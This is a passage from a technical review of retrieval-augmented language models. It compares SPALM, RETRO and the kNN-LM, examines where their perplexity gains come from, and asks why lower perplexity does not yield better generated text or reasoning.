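A gate g, with values between 0 and 1, then blends the average with the context vector h:

z = g ⊙ h + (1 − g) ⊙ m

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The model calculates g from h using a small set of trained weights, and computes its logits from z instead of h. The published formula appears to give one value of g per token, but the paper's charts show a separate value for each of the 512 entries.

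Blending vectors has a different effect from averaging probabilities. If g is a single number, the logits are a weighted sum of those that h and m would give alone, and the softmax turns this sum into a product:

p(w) ∝ p_h(w)^g · p_m(w)^(1−g)

Suppose p_h gives 0.69 to "Michael", 0.30 to "Don" and 0.01 to "Kyle", while p_m gives 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities puts "Don" last, at 0.30. The normalized product with the same weights gives "Don" 0.64, because it is the only name to which both distributions give more than 0.01.

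SPALM can therefore combine the model's own expectation with the retrieved tokens better than a kNN-LM can. But it receives only the tokens, without the sentences they came from. The vector for "1966" is the same regardless of which bridge opened that year, and no further layer processes the combined vector.

Yogatama and colleagues compared SPALM with a kNN-LM and with Transformer-XL, a transformer that also attends to saved vectors from earlier text. The last column gives bits per character, another measure based on log-probability, where lower is better.

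| System | WikiText-103 | News | Wikipedia, by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 19.1 | 15.5 | 1.01 |
| kNN-LM | 18.0 | 15.2 | 1.02 |
| SPALM | 18.3 | 14.0 | 1.00 |

The two retrieval models had almost equal perplexities, 13.1 and 13.0, on the November news articles that Yogatama and colleagues used to choose the kNN-LM's λ. The kNN-LM fell behind on the December test articles, which suggests that SPALM's advantage came mainly from deciding token by token how much to rely on retrieval. There is little sign that SPALM benefited from combining neighbours, since its perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation text was 18.0 with one neighbour and 17.9 with four.

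### Passages inside the layers

RETRO retrieves whole passages and feeds them into the network. Borgeaud and colleagues divided their database into chunks of 64 tokens and stored each chunk with the 64 tokens that followed it. Each chunk's key is the average of the vectors that BERT, an earlier Google network, computes for it. BERT's weights stay frozen, so the keys never need recomputing, and the system can find the neighbours of every training chunk in advance.

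The model also divides its own text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, the system searches for similar stored chunks, which the model uses to predict the next chunk. The system therefore searches only once every 64 tokens. The first chunk has no neighbours because nothing precedes it.

A small transformer of two layers, the neighbour encoder, processes each retrieved passage together with its continuation. It can attend to the chunk that prompted the search, so the vectors for a passage depend on what the model is currently writing. The main network then uses these vectors through chunked cross-attention. For a vector h in the main network and encoded neighbour tokens e_1, e_2 and so on, this step computes

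Σ_j a_j V e_j, where a_j = exp(Qh · Ke_j) / Σ_i exp(Qh · Ke_i)

Q, K and V are trained matrices that turn the vectors into queries, keys and values. The sum runs over the tokens of all the neighbours at once, and the result goes into the rest of the network.

The weighted sum resembles the one in a kNN-LM, but its terms are vectors that can carry context. The encoded vector for "1966" can record that the date belongs to the Severn Bridge. One layer can bring in that date, a later layer can bring in the date of the Humber Bridge, and the network can then compare them. The architecture makes this possible, but the network has to learn to do it during training.

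Borgeaud and colleagues tested several versions of the design on C4, a large collection of web text. They scored a model with 247 million parameters in bits per byte, which measures log-probability per byte of text:

| Version | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.987 |
| Matching chunks only | 0.950 |
| Continuations only | 0.895 |
| Both, cross-attention in the top layer only | 0.831 |
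| Both, cross-attention in every third layer from the sixth | 0.822 |

The continuations helped more than the matching chunks, as expected if the model often copies what came next. But using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains, so the model benefits from seeing a continuation together with the chunk it follows.

When the model used the passages only in its top layer, it kept about 95% of the gain. Letting later layers build on the retrieved text therefore added little for ordinary web text.

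### The comparison on WikiText-103

To compare RETRO with the kNN-LM, Borgeaud and colleagues trained one transformer on WikiText-103 and added each method to it. They built the kNN-LM from the transformer's vectors. For RETRO, they froze the transformer and trained only the neighbour encoder and the cross-attention. Both systems used ten neighbours at test time.

| System | Database | Tokens | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
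|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | – | 21.53 | 22.96 |
| kNN-LM | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.52 | 19.54 |
| RETRO | Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.46 | 18.97 |
| RETRO | C4 | 174 billion | 12.87 | 10.23 |
| RETRO | MassiveText | 1.8 trillion | 3.21 | 3.92 |

RETRO and the nearest-neighbour language model perform similarly when both retrieve from the same Wikipedia text. RETRO's perplexity is 3% lower on the test text, and the difference on the validation text is only 0.06. Processing the retrieved passages inside the network gave almost no advantage over counting the tokens that followed similar contexts.

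Neither method was tested at its best. The kNN-LM used far fewer neighbours than the 1,024 of the 2019 version, and RETRO's new parts were trained only on WikiText-103, which is tiny compared with the training data for a full RETRO model. The result is still a useful check on the objection Borgeaud and colleagues raised in the same paper. If output mixing has a serious weakness in reasoning, it does not show up in perplexity on encyclopedia text.

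The much lower perplexities in the last two rows come from larger databases. A perplexity of 3.92 is far below what a model of this size could reach on unseen text. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute it partly to leakage, as their filters had missed passages in the database that overlapped with the test articles.

RETRO can use such large databases because it needs only one key per 64 tokens. For the 4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, RETRO needs 215 gigabytes, while a kNN-LM with uncompressed keys needs 15 terabytes. The compression used in the 2019 version of kNN-LM would reduce the keys to about 256 gigabytes. MassiveText takes up 93 terabytes even with RETRO's method.

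### Answering questions from passages

Question answering tests the use of retrieved text more directly. Borgeaud and colleagues fine-tuned a RETRO model with 7.5 billion parameters on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia, and gave it 20 passages per question. Its answer exactly matched an accepted one for 45.5% of the questions, compared with 30.4% for a similar model fine-tuned to answer without retrieved passages.

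The 15-point gain is good evidence that RETRO uses the passages. The two models had nearly the same main network, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches in full, so making the right words slightly more probable is not enough. The passages must have changed many answers from wrong to right.

Borgeaud and colleagues did not run the kNN-LM on these questions, so RETRO's score does not allow a direct comparison between the two. RETRO was also fine-tuned on the task and given passages from a search system trained to match questions with answers, advantages that a standard kNN-LM lacks. The score does not show that RETRO combines facts, because a single passage is usually enough to answer a question in this set.

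Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system by Izacard and Grave, scored 51.4 with about a tenth of RETRO's parameters. It pairs the question with each passage, encodes each pair separately, and then attends to all of them while generating the answer. Unlike Fusion-in-Decoder, RETRO did not improve when given more than 20 passages. Borgeaud and colleagues suggested that RETRO relied too little on its neighbour encoder.

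### How much of the gain is copying

A model that can retrieve from its whole training set while predicting may score well by copying. To measure this, Borgeaud and colleagues found the longest run of tokens that each test chunk shared with its ten nearest training chunks. They then measured performance on only the chunks below a given level of overlap. RETRO gained more from overlap than the baseline did, but still outperformed it on chunks that shared no more than eight consecutive tokens with their neighbours. They concluded that RETRO could both copy retrieved text and generalise from it.

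Retrieval helped much less on new text. On 23 Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited after the database was collected, it lowered the largest model's loss from 0.65 to 0.61 bits per byte, a reduction of 6%. On the WikiText-103 validation text, it lowered the same model's perplexity from 10.65 to 2.22, a 66% reduction in the average negative log-probability.

Norlund and colleagues examined the remaining gain in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. A model can still copy a lot when a chunk and its neighbour share eight tokens, so they looked at individual tokens instead of whole chunks. They rebuilt a RETRO model of about 425 million parameters and sorted the test tokens by how many consecutive tokens, ending with the one to be predicted, also appeared in a retrieved neighbour.

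Nearly all the improvement came from tokens that appeared in the neighbours, and retrieval made predictions of other tokens slightly worse on average. When five consecutive tokens matched, the average negative log-probability was 6% of its value for tokens with no match.

This weakens the original claim but does not prove that RETRO only copies blindly. A model that found the right answer in a passage would also produce a token that appears there, so the method counts successful reading as overlap. The result for tokens absent from the neighbours is stronger evidence, because some of RETRO's gain should have appeared there if it often worked out new conclusions from its passages, such as the number of years between two dates. An average over all such tokens could still hide a few successes, and Norlund and colleagues used a database only about 2.5% as large as the original.

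Overlapping words also mattered more than similar meaning in choosing the passages. In *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of rebuilt model but replaced the search by meaning with BM25. Perplexity fell from 10.87 to 8.95 with no retraining; without retrieval, it was 14.00. Drozdov and colleagues had similarly found that the kNN-LM's gain on WikiText-103 depended heavily on repeated phrases. RETRO's design allows it to do more than a kNN-LM, but both seem to lower perplexity in much the same way.

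### Pretraining with retrieval at a larger scale

In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues, mostly from NVIDIA, tested whether RETRO's better perplexity carried over to other tasks. They trained RETRO models and ordinary GPT models of up to 9.5 billion parameters on the same 330 billion tokens. Retrieval cut perplexity by 20% to 27% at the three sizes with published figures for both kinds of model. Average accuracy on nine tasks without fine-tuning rose by only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across the four sizes tested.

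Their question-answering experiments are more informative because they varied where the passages entered the model. All the systems below were fine-tuned and scored by exact match. TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions.

| System | Where the passages enter | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | No passages | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO | Internal layers | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT | Input | 50.9 | 60.9 |
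| RETRO++ | Best passage in the input, others in internal layers | 54.1 | 66.7 |

On Natural Questions, an ordinary GPT with passages in its input beat RETRO by 10 points. RETRO++, which moves just the best passage from RETRO's neighbour encoder to its input, scored 13 points higher than RETRO. RETRO's special layers therefore worked less well for this task than ordinary attention over text in the input. Pretraining with retrieval still seems to have helped, since RETRO++ beat the fine-tuned GPT on both datasets.

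Fine-tuning was important for the models that took retrieved passages as part of their input. When Wang and colleagues put a retrieved passage before the question without any fine-tuning, GPT's accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped to about 24.5%. They suggested that irrelevant text had too much influence on the model's answers.

A follow-up, *InstructRetro*, raises doubts about what pretraining with retrieval teaches. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) continued training a 43-billion-parameter GPT model with RETRO's method on another 100 billion tokens, then taught it to follow instructions. The resulting model scored 7% higher on average than a comparable GPT on eight question-answering and reading tasks. But its results were about the same when they removed the neighbour encoder and used only the main network.

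The improvement on these tasks therefore did not depend on the encoder. Continued training with retrieval may have made the main network better at using passages in its input. But the experiment is not a fair test of the encoder's potential, because the team had switched the encoder off while training the model to follow instructions.

### Questions that need several facts

More recent tests use questions whose answers depend on several passages. They mostly cover models that read the passages in their input, the main alternative to output mixing, so they don't show how well RETRO works.

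*DocHop-QA* (2025) measures finding the evidence separately from using it. A model scored 10.2 with only the question, 28.2 with five retrieved passages, and 48.5 with exactly the right passages. People with access to the full documents scored 58.6. Retrieving the wrong passages accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the model with retrieval and people, and the other third remained when the model had the right ones.

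Finding all the evidence is much harder than finding some of it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports results for 2,255 questions that each require two to four facts. The top ten search results contained at least one of the facts for 82% of the questions, but all the facts for only 19%. Many answers that seem to result from poor reasoning may therefore result from incomplete search results.

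Some errors arise from how models use the text they retrieve. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined the steps needed to answer multi-hop questions on three benchmarks. In nearly half of the steps that failed, the system had retrieved the right passage but did not extract the fact from it. None of the retrieval improvements they tried fixed these failures. Fang and colleagues similarly concluded that where retrieval did not help on MMLU, the model more often ignored the added text than was misled by it.

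Training can help with both problems. *R1-Searcher* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach models to search while working through a question. After training on 8,148 questions, the models improved substantially on questions requiring several facts, including test sets that had supplied none of the training questions. Simply adding passages to the prompt was less reliable. By one of the paper's two measures, it raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0% on one test set but lowered it from 34.6% to 29.2% on another. Because the trained models could search again after reading each result, it is unclear how much of their improvement came from searching better and how much from combining the facts better.

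## Where the perplexity gain comes from, and why generated text does not improve

A datastore of new text can lower perplexity because it holds information that the base model was not trained on. The main result of 2019 is harder to explain, because the kNN-LM searched only its base model's training text, and perplexity still fell by 14%. Much of that gain depended on phrases shared between the training and test text, but the base model had already trained on those phrases. To find out why looking them up again helped, Xu and colleagues expressed the kNN-LM as a language model with two output layers, then changed one part at a time.

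### The datastore as a second output layer

The datastore resembles the base model's output layer, which compares the context vector with one vector per token. Each stored key also belongs to a token, so the datastore works like a second table of token vectors, with thousands of vectors per token on average instead of one. One formula covers both:

p = (1 − λ) · softmax(W_sm · h_sm) + λ · M · softmax(mask_k(W_ds ⊗ h_ds) / τ)

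The first term is the base model's prediction, where W_sm is its table of token vectors and h_sm is the output of the last feed-forward network. In the second term, W_ds is the datastore, with one row per key, and h_ds is the query. The symbol ⊗ is the similarity measure, either negative squared distance or the dot product. The function mask_k keeps the k highest scores and gives every other entry a probability of zero. The temperature is τ, and the matrix M adds up the probabilities of entries that hold the same token.

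If the datastore had one row per vocabulary token and the mask kept every row, the second term would be an ordinary output layer. The kNN-LM differs from an output layer in the number of vectors, the layer that supplies the query, the similarity measure, the temperature and the use of approximate search. Any of these differences could explain the gain.

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with 268 million parameters on WikiText-103, using a vocabulary of 33,000 tokens, compared with about 260,000 in the 2019 model. The datastore held nearly 150 million entries, or roughly 4,500 per vocabulary token, and lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 19.17. The choice of similarity measure made little difference, since the dot product gave 19.10.

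### How much each difference explains

To separate the effect of the layer from that of the datastore, Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a small trained table that had one vector per token. They froze the rest of the network and trained the table to predict the next token. All the systems below use the dot product:

| Second component | Vector it uses | Perplexity after mixing |
|---|---|---|
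| None | – | 21.75 |
| Datastore | Feed-forward input | 19.10 |
| Datastore | Feed-forward output | 21.10 |
| Trained table | Feed-forward input | 20.35 |
| Trained table | Feed-forward output | 20.69 |

Xu and colleagues estimate that the trained table that used the feed-forward input recovered about 55% of the kNN-LM's gain without any search. On its own, the table had a perplexity of 22.58, which was worse than the base model's. Mixing the two models' predictions helped because they worked from different layers and made different errors.

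The last row makes that 55% harder to interpret. Its new table took the feed-forward output, the same input as the base model's own output layer, yet it recovered about 40% of the datastore's gain. Most of this came from the extra training, since the new table alone had a perplexity of 20.92. Some of the gain credited to using a different layer may therefore come simply from training a second output table.

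Perplexity fell almost linearly as Xu and colleagues enlarged the datastore from 5% to 100% of its full size. They also gave the trained table up to nine vectors per token, but this brought no consistent improvement. They suspected that the trained vectors for a token ended up close together, whereas the datastore's keys come from different contexts.

Approximate search unexpectedly gave better results than exact search. With exact neighbours and exact distances, perplexity was 19.74 instead of 19.17, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Xu and colleagues suggested that exact search makes the neighbour distribution fit the training text too closely, and that small errors prevent this. Words that appear in many contexts benefited most from approximate neighbours, while "Francisco", which nearly always follows "San", did better with exact ones. The same effect might explain why He and colleagues'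 shortened vectors improved perplexity.

This seems to contradict the 2019 experiments, in which recomputing the exact distances lowered perplexity. The temperature explains part of the conflict. Many of the 1,024 neighbours share a token, so the neighbour distribution is usually more peaked than the base model's, and the best temperature for flattening it depends on how the system computes distances. After Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature for each set-up, exact distances gave better results than approximate ones on the full datastore, as in 2019. Choosing the neighbours approximately still helped slightly. In some set-ups, the default temperature gave a perplexity 3.7% higher than the best temperature did.

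The trained table lowered perplexity by about 6.5% and approximate search by about 2.6%, while the full kNN-LM lowered it by 12%. These figures come from different comparisons, so the separate effects can't be added to explain the whole gain.

Xu and colleagues also compared the datastore with a second transformer of the same design, trained from a different random initialization. Mixing the two transformers gave a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than the kNN-LM, so a drop of this size does not prove that a system gained anything by looking up text. However, a mixture of three transformers and the datastore did considerably better than a mixture of four transformers, so the datastore did add something that another transformer did not.

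The benefit also shrank as the base model improved. Adding a datastore lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 14.84 to 12.55, but GPT-2 Large's only from 10.56 to 9.76.

### Testing the softmax bottleneck

Another possible cause is the softmax bottleneck. The output layer computes all 33,000 logits from a vector of 1,024 numbers, so it cannot produce some combinations of logits. A datastore with millions of keys is far less constrained. Xu and colleagues considered this explanation plausible, although none of their more flexible output layers came close to matching the datastore.

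Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, tested the idea directly. For each prediction, they took the kNN-LM's final distribution and searched for the vector z that would bring the base model's output layer as close to it as possible:

z* = argmin_z KL( softmax(W_sm · z) ‖ p_kNN-LM )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the bottleneck caused the difference in perplexity, even the best vector would leave the output layer with a perplexity close to the base model's. Instead, it matched the kNN-LM:

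| System | Perplexity on WikiText |
|---|---|
| Base model | 20.13 |
| kNN-LM | 16.92 |
| Output layer with the best vector | 16.76 |
| Last feed-forward network and output layer with the best vector | 16.78 |

This is strong evidence against the bottleneck as the cause. The output layer can express the better predictions, but the earlier layers don't supply the vectors that would produce them.

It remains unclear why they don't. Chiang and colleagues found one possible obstacle when they repeated the search in much smaller steps. The search lowered perplexity only to 19.97 when it worked through the last feed-forward network, compared with 16.70 when it worked on the output layer alone. Training also adjusts a network in small steps, so the feed-forward network may make good vectors hard to reach. In a further test, models without this network learned faster at first, but this doesn't show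 that they would end up better.

### Irrelevant detail in the training text

Chiang and colleagues then considered whether the base model learns facts in too narrow a form. Training text often states a fact together with irrelevant details. In their example, "I was drunk when I left the party, so it was dangerous to drive", the danger has nothing to do with leaving the party. A model might learn to predict the ending only when the text also mentions leaving the party, a problem Chiang and colleagues call over-specification.

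The synthetic dataset Macondo tests whether a language model trained on sentences with irrelevant details can predict the same facts when those details are left out. It has 500 invented villagers, 100 with one child, 100 with two, and so on up to five. Each training sentence includes an irrelevant detail, as in "Sal Gougis, who used to live in Chichester, is the parent of Montgomery". The matching test sentence is "Sal Gougis is the parent of Montgomery". A perfect model would divide the probability equally among a villager's children.

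Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the training sentences, then added a datastore. They reported average log-probabilities, which correspond to these typical probabilities for a correct child's name after 16,000 training steps:

| Children | Perfect model | GPT-2 XL | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 36% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 33% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
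| 5 | 20% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Retrieval usually helped, but only a little. The query for "Sal Gougis is the parent of" can find stored sentences about Gougis even though they contain an extra clause, so omitting the clause hurts the retrieval model somewhat less than the base model. Both models remained far below the ideal, and for villagers with five children the datastore made almost no difference by the end of training. Over-specification could explain part of the gain on ordinary text, but Macondo doesn't show how much.

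GPT-2 XL did little better than GPT-2 Small, and Mistral 7B showed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed on a version written as questions and answers. Chiang and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, and that it may be a fundamental limitation of language-model training. The second conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because they fine-tuned models from 2023 and earlier on small sets of artificial sentences, which is very different from pretraining a current model on many descriptions of the same fact.

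They proposed replacing retrieval with a small neural network, trained on the datastore's pairs to predict the token from the key. The network has one hidden layer and needs less than 4% of the datastore's storage. Its predictions are mixed with the base model's in the usual way. On Macondo, the network lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, while retrieval lowered it only to 17.69. On WikiText, the network lowered perplexity from 20.13 to 18.68, 45% of the datastore's gain.

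The trained table of Xu and colleagues had recovered about the same share. A small addition to the output therefore seems able to provide roughly half of the gain on WikiText without searching stored text. Neither replacement accounts for the other half.

### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues attributed much of the method's success to rare patterns, including facts. Nishida and colleagues found instead that the neighbours gave rare tokens less probability on average than the base model did. They also found that a phrase's frequency was almost unrelated to that of the token following it, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.01, which may explain why the hand-picked examples of 2019 gave a different impression. A rare passage about Anzac Day, for example, can lead to a fairly common word such as "honour", so the method can succeed in an unusual context without being good at predicting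 unusual words.

One test passage described honey bees that moved less as they became more "intoxicated", a token with only five entries in the datastore. The two closest neighbours supplied "in" and "with", and the right word came third. The neighbours gave "intoxicated" an average probability of 0.137 across all its occurrences in the test text, while the base model gave it 0.518.

Changing the search settings did not solve the problem. With 16 neighbours, the search missed the correct token more than half the time if that token had fewer than about 10,000 entries in the datastore. Retrieving 1,024 neighbours found more of these tokens but also brought in many wrong ones, so the probability of the correct token barely changed. Raising the temperature made the shortfall worse. Smaller GPT-2 models gave similar results.

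Retrieval can still help with rare words in another way. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested whether it helps models recognise correct grammar in sentences that contain rare words. Each item was a pair of sentences, such as "The dog that chased the cats is tired" and "The dog that chased the cats are tired", and the model had to give the grammatical one a higher probability. The pairs covered subject–verb agreement, questions with words such as "who", and relative clauses such as "that chased the cats".

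Liu and Kim used GPT-2 XL and a small GPT-2 model that they trained on 50 million words resembling the language a child hears. They sorted the pairs by the average frequency of their content words. Low-frequency pairs averaged fewer than 1,000 occurrences per word and high-frequency pairs more than 10,000. The main experiment used 16 neighbours, a mixing weight of 0.25 and a datastore of whole sequences, although storing single tokens instead made little difference. These are the accuracies for GPT-2 XL, where guessing would give 50%:

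| Type of sentence | Word frequency | Base model | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | High | 96% | 95% |
| Subject–verb agreement | Low | 71% | 83% |
| Questions | High | 93% | 93% |
| Questions | Low | 69% | 74% |
| Relative clauses | High | 89% | 95% |
| Relative clauses | Low | 41% | 70% |

Retrieval raised accuracy by an average of 15 percentage points on low-frequency pairs and 2 points on high-frequency pairs. For the model trained on child-like language, accuracy rose 14 points on low-frequency pairs and fell 1 point on high-frequency pairs. Even with retrieval, low-frequency pairs remained harder in every category.

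The neighbours helped mainly by supplying examples of the same grammatical structure. For low-frequency pairs, randomly chosen neighbours with the right structure helped more than closely matched neighbours without it. Searching by word meaning alone usually gave no benefit and often lowered accuracy. Using 16 neighbours worked better than using 1 or 1,024 on low-frequency pairs of every type.

These findings are compatible with those of Nishida and colleagues, who measured the probability of the rare word itself. In Liu and Kim's test, the choice can depend on a common word such as "is" or "that", with rare words only in the rest of the sentence. A datastore can then supply a familiar sentence pattern even if it has few examples of the rare words. Liu and Kim's result, which is limited to three kinds of English sentence and two models, supports the claim that retrieval can help with sentences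 containing rare words without making the model better at producing those words. This claim is narrower than the one made in 2019.

### Testing the text that the systems write

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* tested whether lower perplexity leads to better writing. Wang, Song and colleagues took 5,000 passages from the WikiText-103 validation set, gave each system the first 128 tokens of each, and had it write the next 256. They tested three models whose perplexity had fallen with the addition of a datastore: GPT-2 Small (from 14.8 to 12.6), the transformer of Khandelwal and colleagues (from 17.96 to 16.06), and TRIME, which is trained to use retrieval (from 17.0 to 15.5).

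Their main measure was MAUVE, which compares a large set of generated texts with human-written ones and gives a higher score when the two sets are more alike. They also had a version of GPT-3 compute the perplexity of the generated text, and checked how many of the names in the real continuation also appeared in the generated one, using a score that penalises extra names as well as missing ones. Each entry in the table gives the result without retrieval, then with it:

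| System | MAUVE (higher is better) | GPT-3 perplexity (lower is better) | Match of names (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 77.7 → 79.2 | 13.1 → 14.8 | 14.2 → 13.1 |
| Transformer of 2019 | 89.5 → 90.7 | 20.4 → 28.9 | 12.1 → 9.8 |
| TRIME | 90.6 → 87.3 | 22.2 → 23.8 | 11.3 → 9.8 |

Retrieval raised MAUVE slightly for two systems and lowered it for TRIME, and it worsened the other two measures for all three. The result for names is especially relevant to claims about factual recall, because one might expect a datastore of Wikipedia articles to supply the right people and places. But a continuation can be accurate without mentioning the same names as the original, so the score is only a rough guide to accuracy.

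Some of the increase in GPT-3 perplexity may reflect more varied writing. The systems repeated words slightly less when they used retrieval, and repetitive text is easy to predict.

These results came from nucleus sampling, which draws each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, here 0.8. Other decoding methods led to the same conclusion. When GPT-2 Small drew from its 40 most likely tokens, MAUVE was 87.1 without retrieval and 87.5 with it. When it always took the most likely token, the scores were 2.3 and 2.4. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, often produced repetitive text and also scored poorly.

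Wang, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on PG-19, the collection of books, with a GPT-2 Small model fine-tuned on books and a datastore of 98 million tokens. Retrieval raised MAUVE from 8.0 to 9.3, but GPT-3 perplexity and name matching again got worse. This is a weaker test of whether lower perplexity leads to better writing, because retrieval lowered the model's perplexity only from 28.9 to 28.2.

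Human readers had no clear preference either. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, one from GPT-2 Small alone and one from the same model with retrieval. They preferred the version without retrieval 51% of the time and found 37% of the choices difficult. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs. With so few pairs and so little agreement, a modest difference in either direction could have gone undetected, but the results show no sign of an improvement to match the 15% fall in perplexity.

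Both versions made serious errors. GPT-2 without retrieval described a man born in 1584 who was still holding office in 1742. With retrieval, it wrote that the northbound side of a highway curved both northeast and northwest.

These models were small, and Wang, Song and colleagues acknowledged that the models' poor writing made the comparison difficult. Their result also does not apply to all generated text. In machine translation, a datastore improved BLEU scores considerably, even though the system generated the whole translation. The source sentence limits what a translation can say, and the output is usually short, whereas a Wikipedia article can continue in many ways and has to stay coherent for much longer.

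### Large gains on a few tokens

Wang, Song and colleagues examined individual predictions for an explanation. On their WikiText-103 passages, retrieval raised the probability of the true next token in 42% of cases and lowered it in the rest. No part of speech improved in a majority of cases, and verbs, pronouns and adjectives each improved in less than 40%. These results are compatible with Drozdov and colleagues' finding that retrieval lowered average perplexity for every part of speech they examined.

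With λ at 0.25, no token can lose more than a quarter of its base probability. If the 42% figure applies to GPT-2 Small's fall in perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, the tokens that improved must therefore have become between 1.5 and 2.2 times as likely on average, depending on how much probability the other 58% lost.

In one example, the word after "It took the team until the middle of the season" was "to". The base model gave this word a probability of 0.78, and retrieval lowered it to 0.64. The loss is minor when scoring existing text, but during generation it raises the chance of drawing a different word from 22% to 36%, before nucleus sampling removes the least likely options. Although another word might also be acceptable, a system makes hundreds of these choices in a long passage, and a poor one can affect everything that follows.

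A made-up passage of ten tokens shows how perplexity and sampling can move in opposite directions. Suppose the base model gives nine of the true tokens a probability of 0.5 and the tenth a probability of 0.001. Retrieval lowers the first nine to 0.4 and raises the tenth to 0.1, which is possible with λ at 0.25:

| Measure | Base model | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| Average probability of the true token | 0.45 | 0.37 |

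Perplexity falls by 23% because the tenth token has become 100 times as likely. But if the system samples one token at each position, given the correct text before it, it will now choose the true token 37% of the time instead of 45%. It will usually get even the tenth token wrong, although that token accounts for the whole improvement in perplexity.

Nishida and colleagues interpreted the 58% of tokens that got worse as mainly rare ones. This fits their own results, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Wang, Song and colleagues' examples of tokens that got worse included common words such as "to" and "people". Wang, Song and colleagues proposed that the losses on most tokens cancel out the gains on the rest when the system generates text. They did not test this, for instance by using retrieval only where it was likely to help, so it remains a plausible hypothesis.

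### Searching with generated text

Perplexity tests also give the model the original human-written text before each prediction, so a poor prediction does not affect the next one. When the model generates text, each query depends on the model's own earlier choices, which may be mistaken or unlike anything in the training text. Researchers call this difference between training and use exposure bias.

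Exposure bias may explain why, as the generated text grew longer, the neighbour distribution became uncertain faster than the base model's. Wang, Song and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy:

H(p) = −Σ_w p(w) log p(w)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. For the neighbour distribution, a rise suggests that the retrieved entries varied more in their next tokens. However, entropy does not measure accuracy, and several different continuations may all be reasonable.

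The system gave the neighbours a fixed mixing weight, however uncertain their predictions became. They still supplied a quarter of the final probability at the end of a passage, when they may have been least useful. Retrieval could also make errors harder to correct. A language model can often recover from a clumsy phrase by relying on other recent text, but a search based on that phrase may find similarly clumsy passages and make another clumsy phrase more likely. Wang, Song and colleagues suggested this possibility but did not test it.

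Tuning may cause some of the problem. The mixing weight that gave the lowest perplexity did not always give the highest MAUVE score. A weight chosen for generation, or one that falls when the neighbours disagree, might therefore work better than the fixed weights in these experiments.

### What an average over tokens can hide

The same averaging could hide a weakness in reasoning. Most tokens in ordinary text finish a phrase, repeat a name or follow from the grammar, and only a few state a conclusion that depends on combining facts. Suppose one token in a hundred does so, and retrieval lowers the probability of each such token by a quarter, the most it can when λ is 0.25. These losses would raise perplexity by only about 0.3%, far less than a 14% improvement from the other tokens would lower it.

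Yet a loss of that size can change an answer. If the base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, and all the neighbours give the wrong one, mixing lowers the right answer to 0.375 and raises the wrong one to 0.475. Perplexity on ordinary text would barely change, but a test that scores the final answer would mark the answer wrong.

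## Tests on reasoning tasks, 2023 to 2025

Two groups tested the kNN-LM on tasks scored on the final answer, where a loss of this kind would show. One used small models and supplied the facts each question required. The other used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and searched large datastores. Both concluded that output mixing does not help a model reason, though some of their evidence has simpler explanations.

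### Giving each system the facts

A system that retrieves text can give a wrong answer because its search missed a fact or because its model failed to use the retrieved facts. *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) separated these causes by controlling what each system could retrieve.

The main test, EntailmentBank, consists of science questions whose answers follow from several short statements. One question is what type of body Phobos is. No single statement gives the answer, but "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets" together suggest that Phobos is a moon. The harder version supplies up to 25 statements per question. Up to 12 of them are necessary, and the rest mostly mention the same things as the question without helping to answer it.

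In the easiest condition, BehnamGhader and colleagues supplied the conclusion, "Phobos is a kind of moon", so the system only had to copy from it. In another condition, they supplied the necessary statements without the conclusion. The difference between the two scores indicates how much worse a model does when it has to combine facts. They then added the distracting statements, and finally let each system run its own search.

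The five systems had between 220 and 270 million parameters. The kNN-LM was the WikiText-103 model of 2019, with λ set to 0.65. Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, was given the statements in its input. Fusion-in-Decoder and ATLAS attended to all the statements while generating the answer. REALM also processed each statement together with the question, but took its answer from a single statement.

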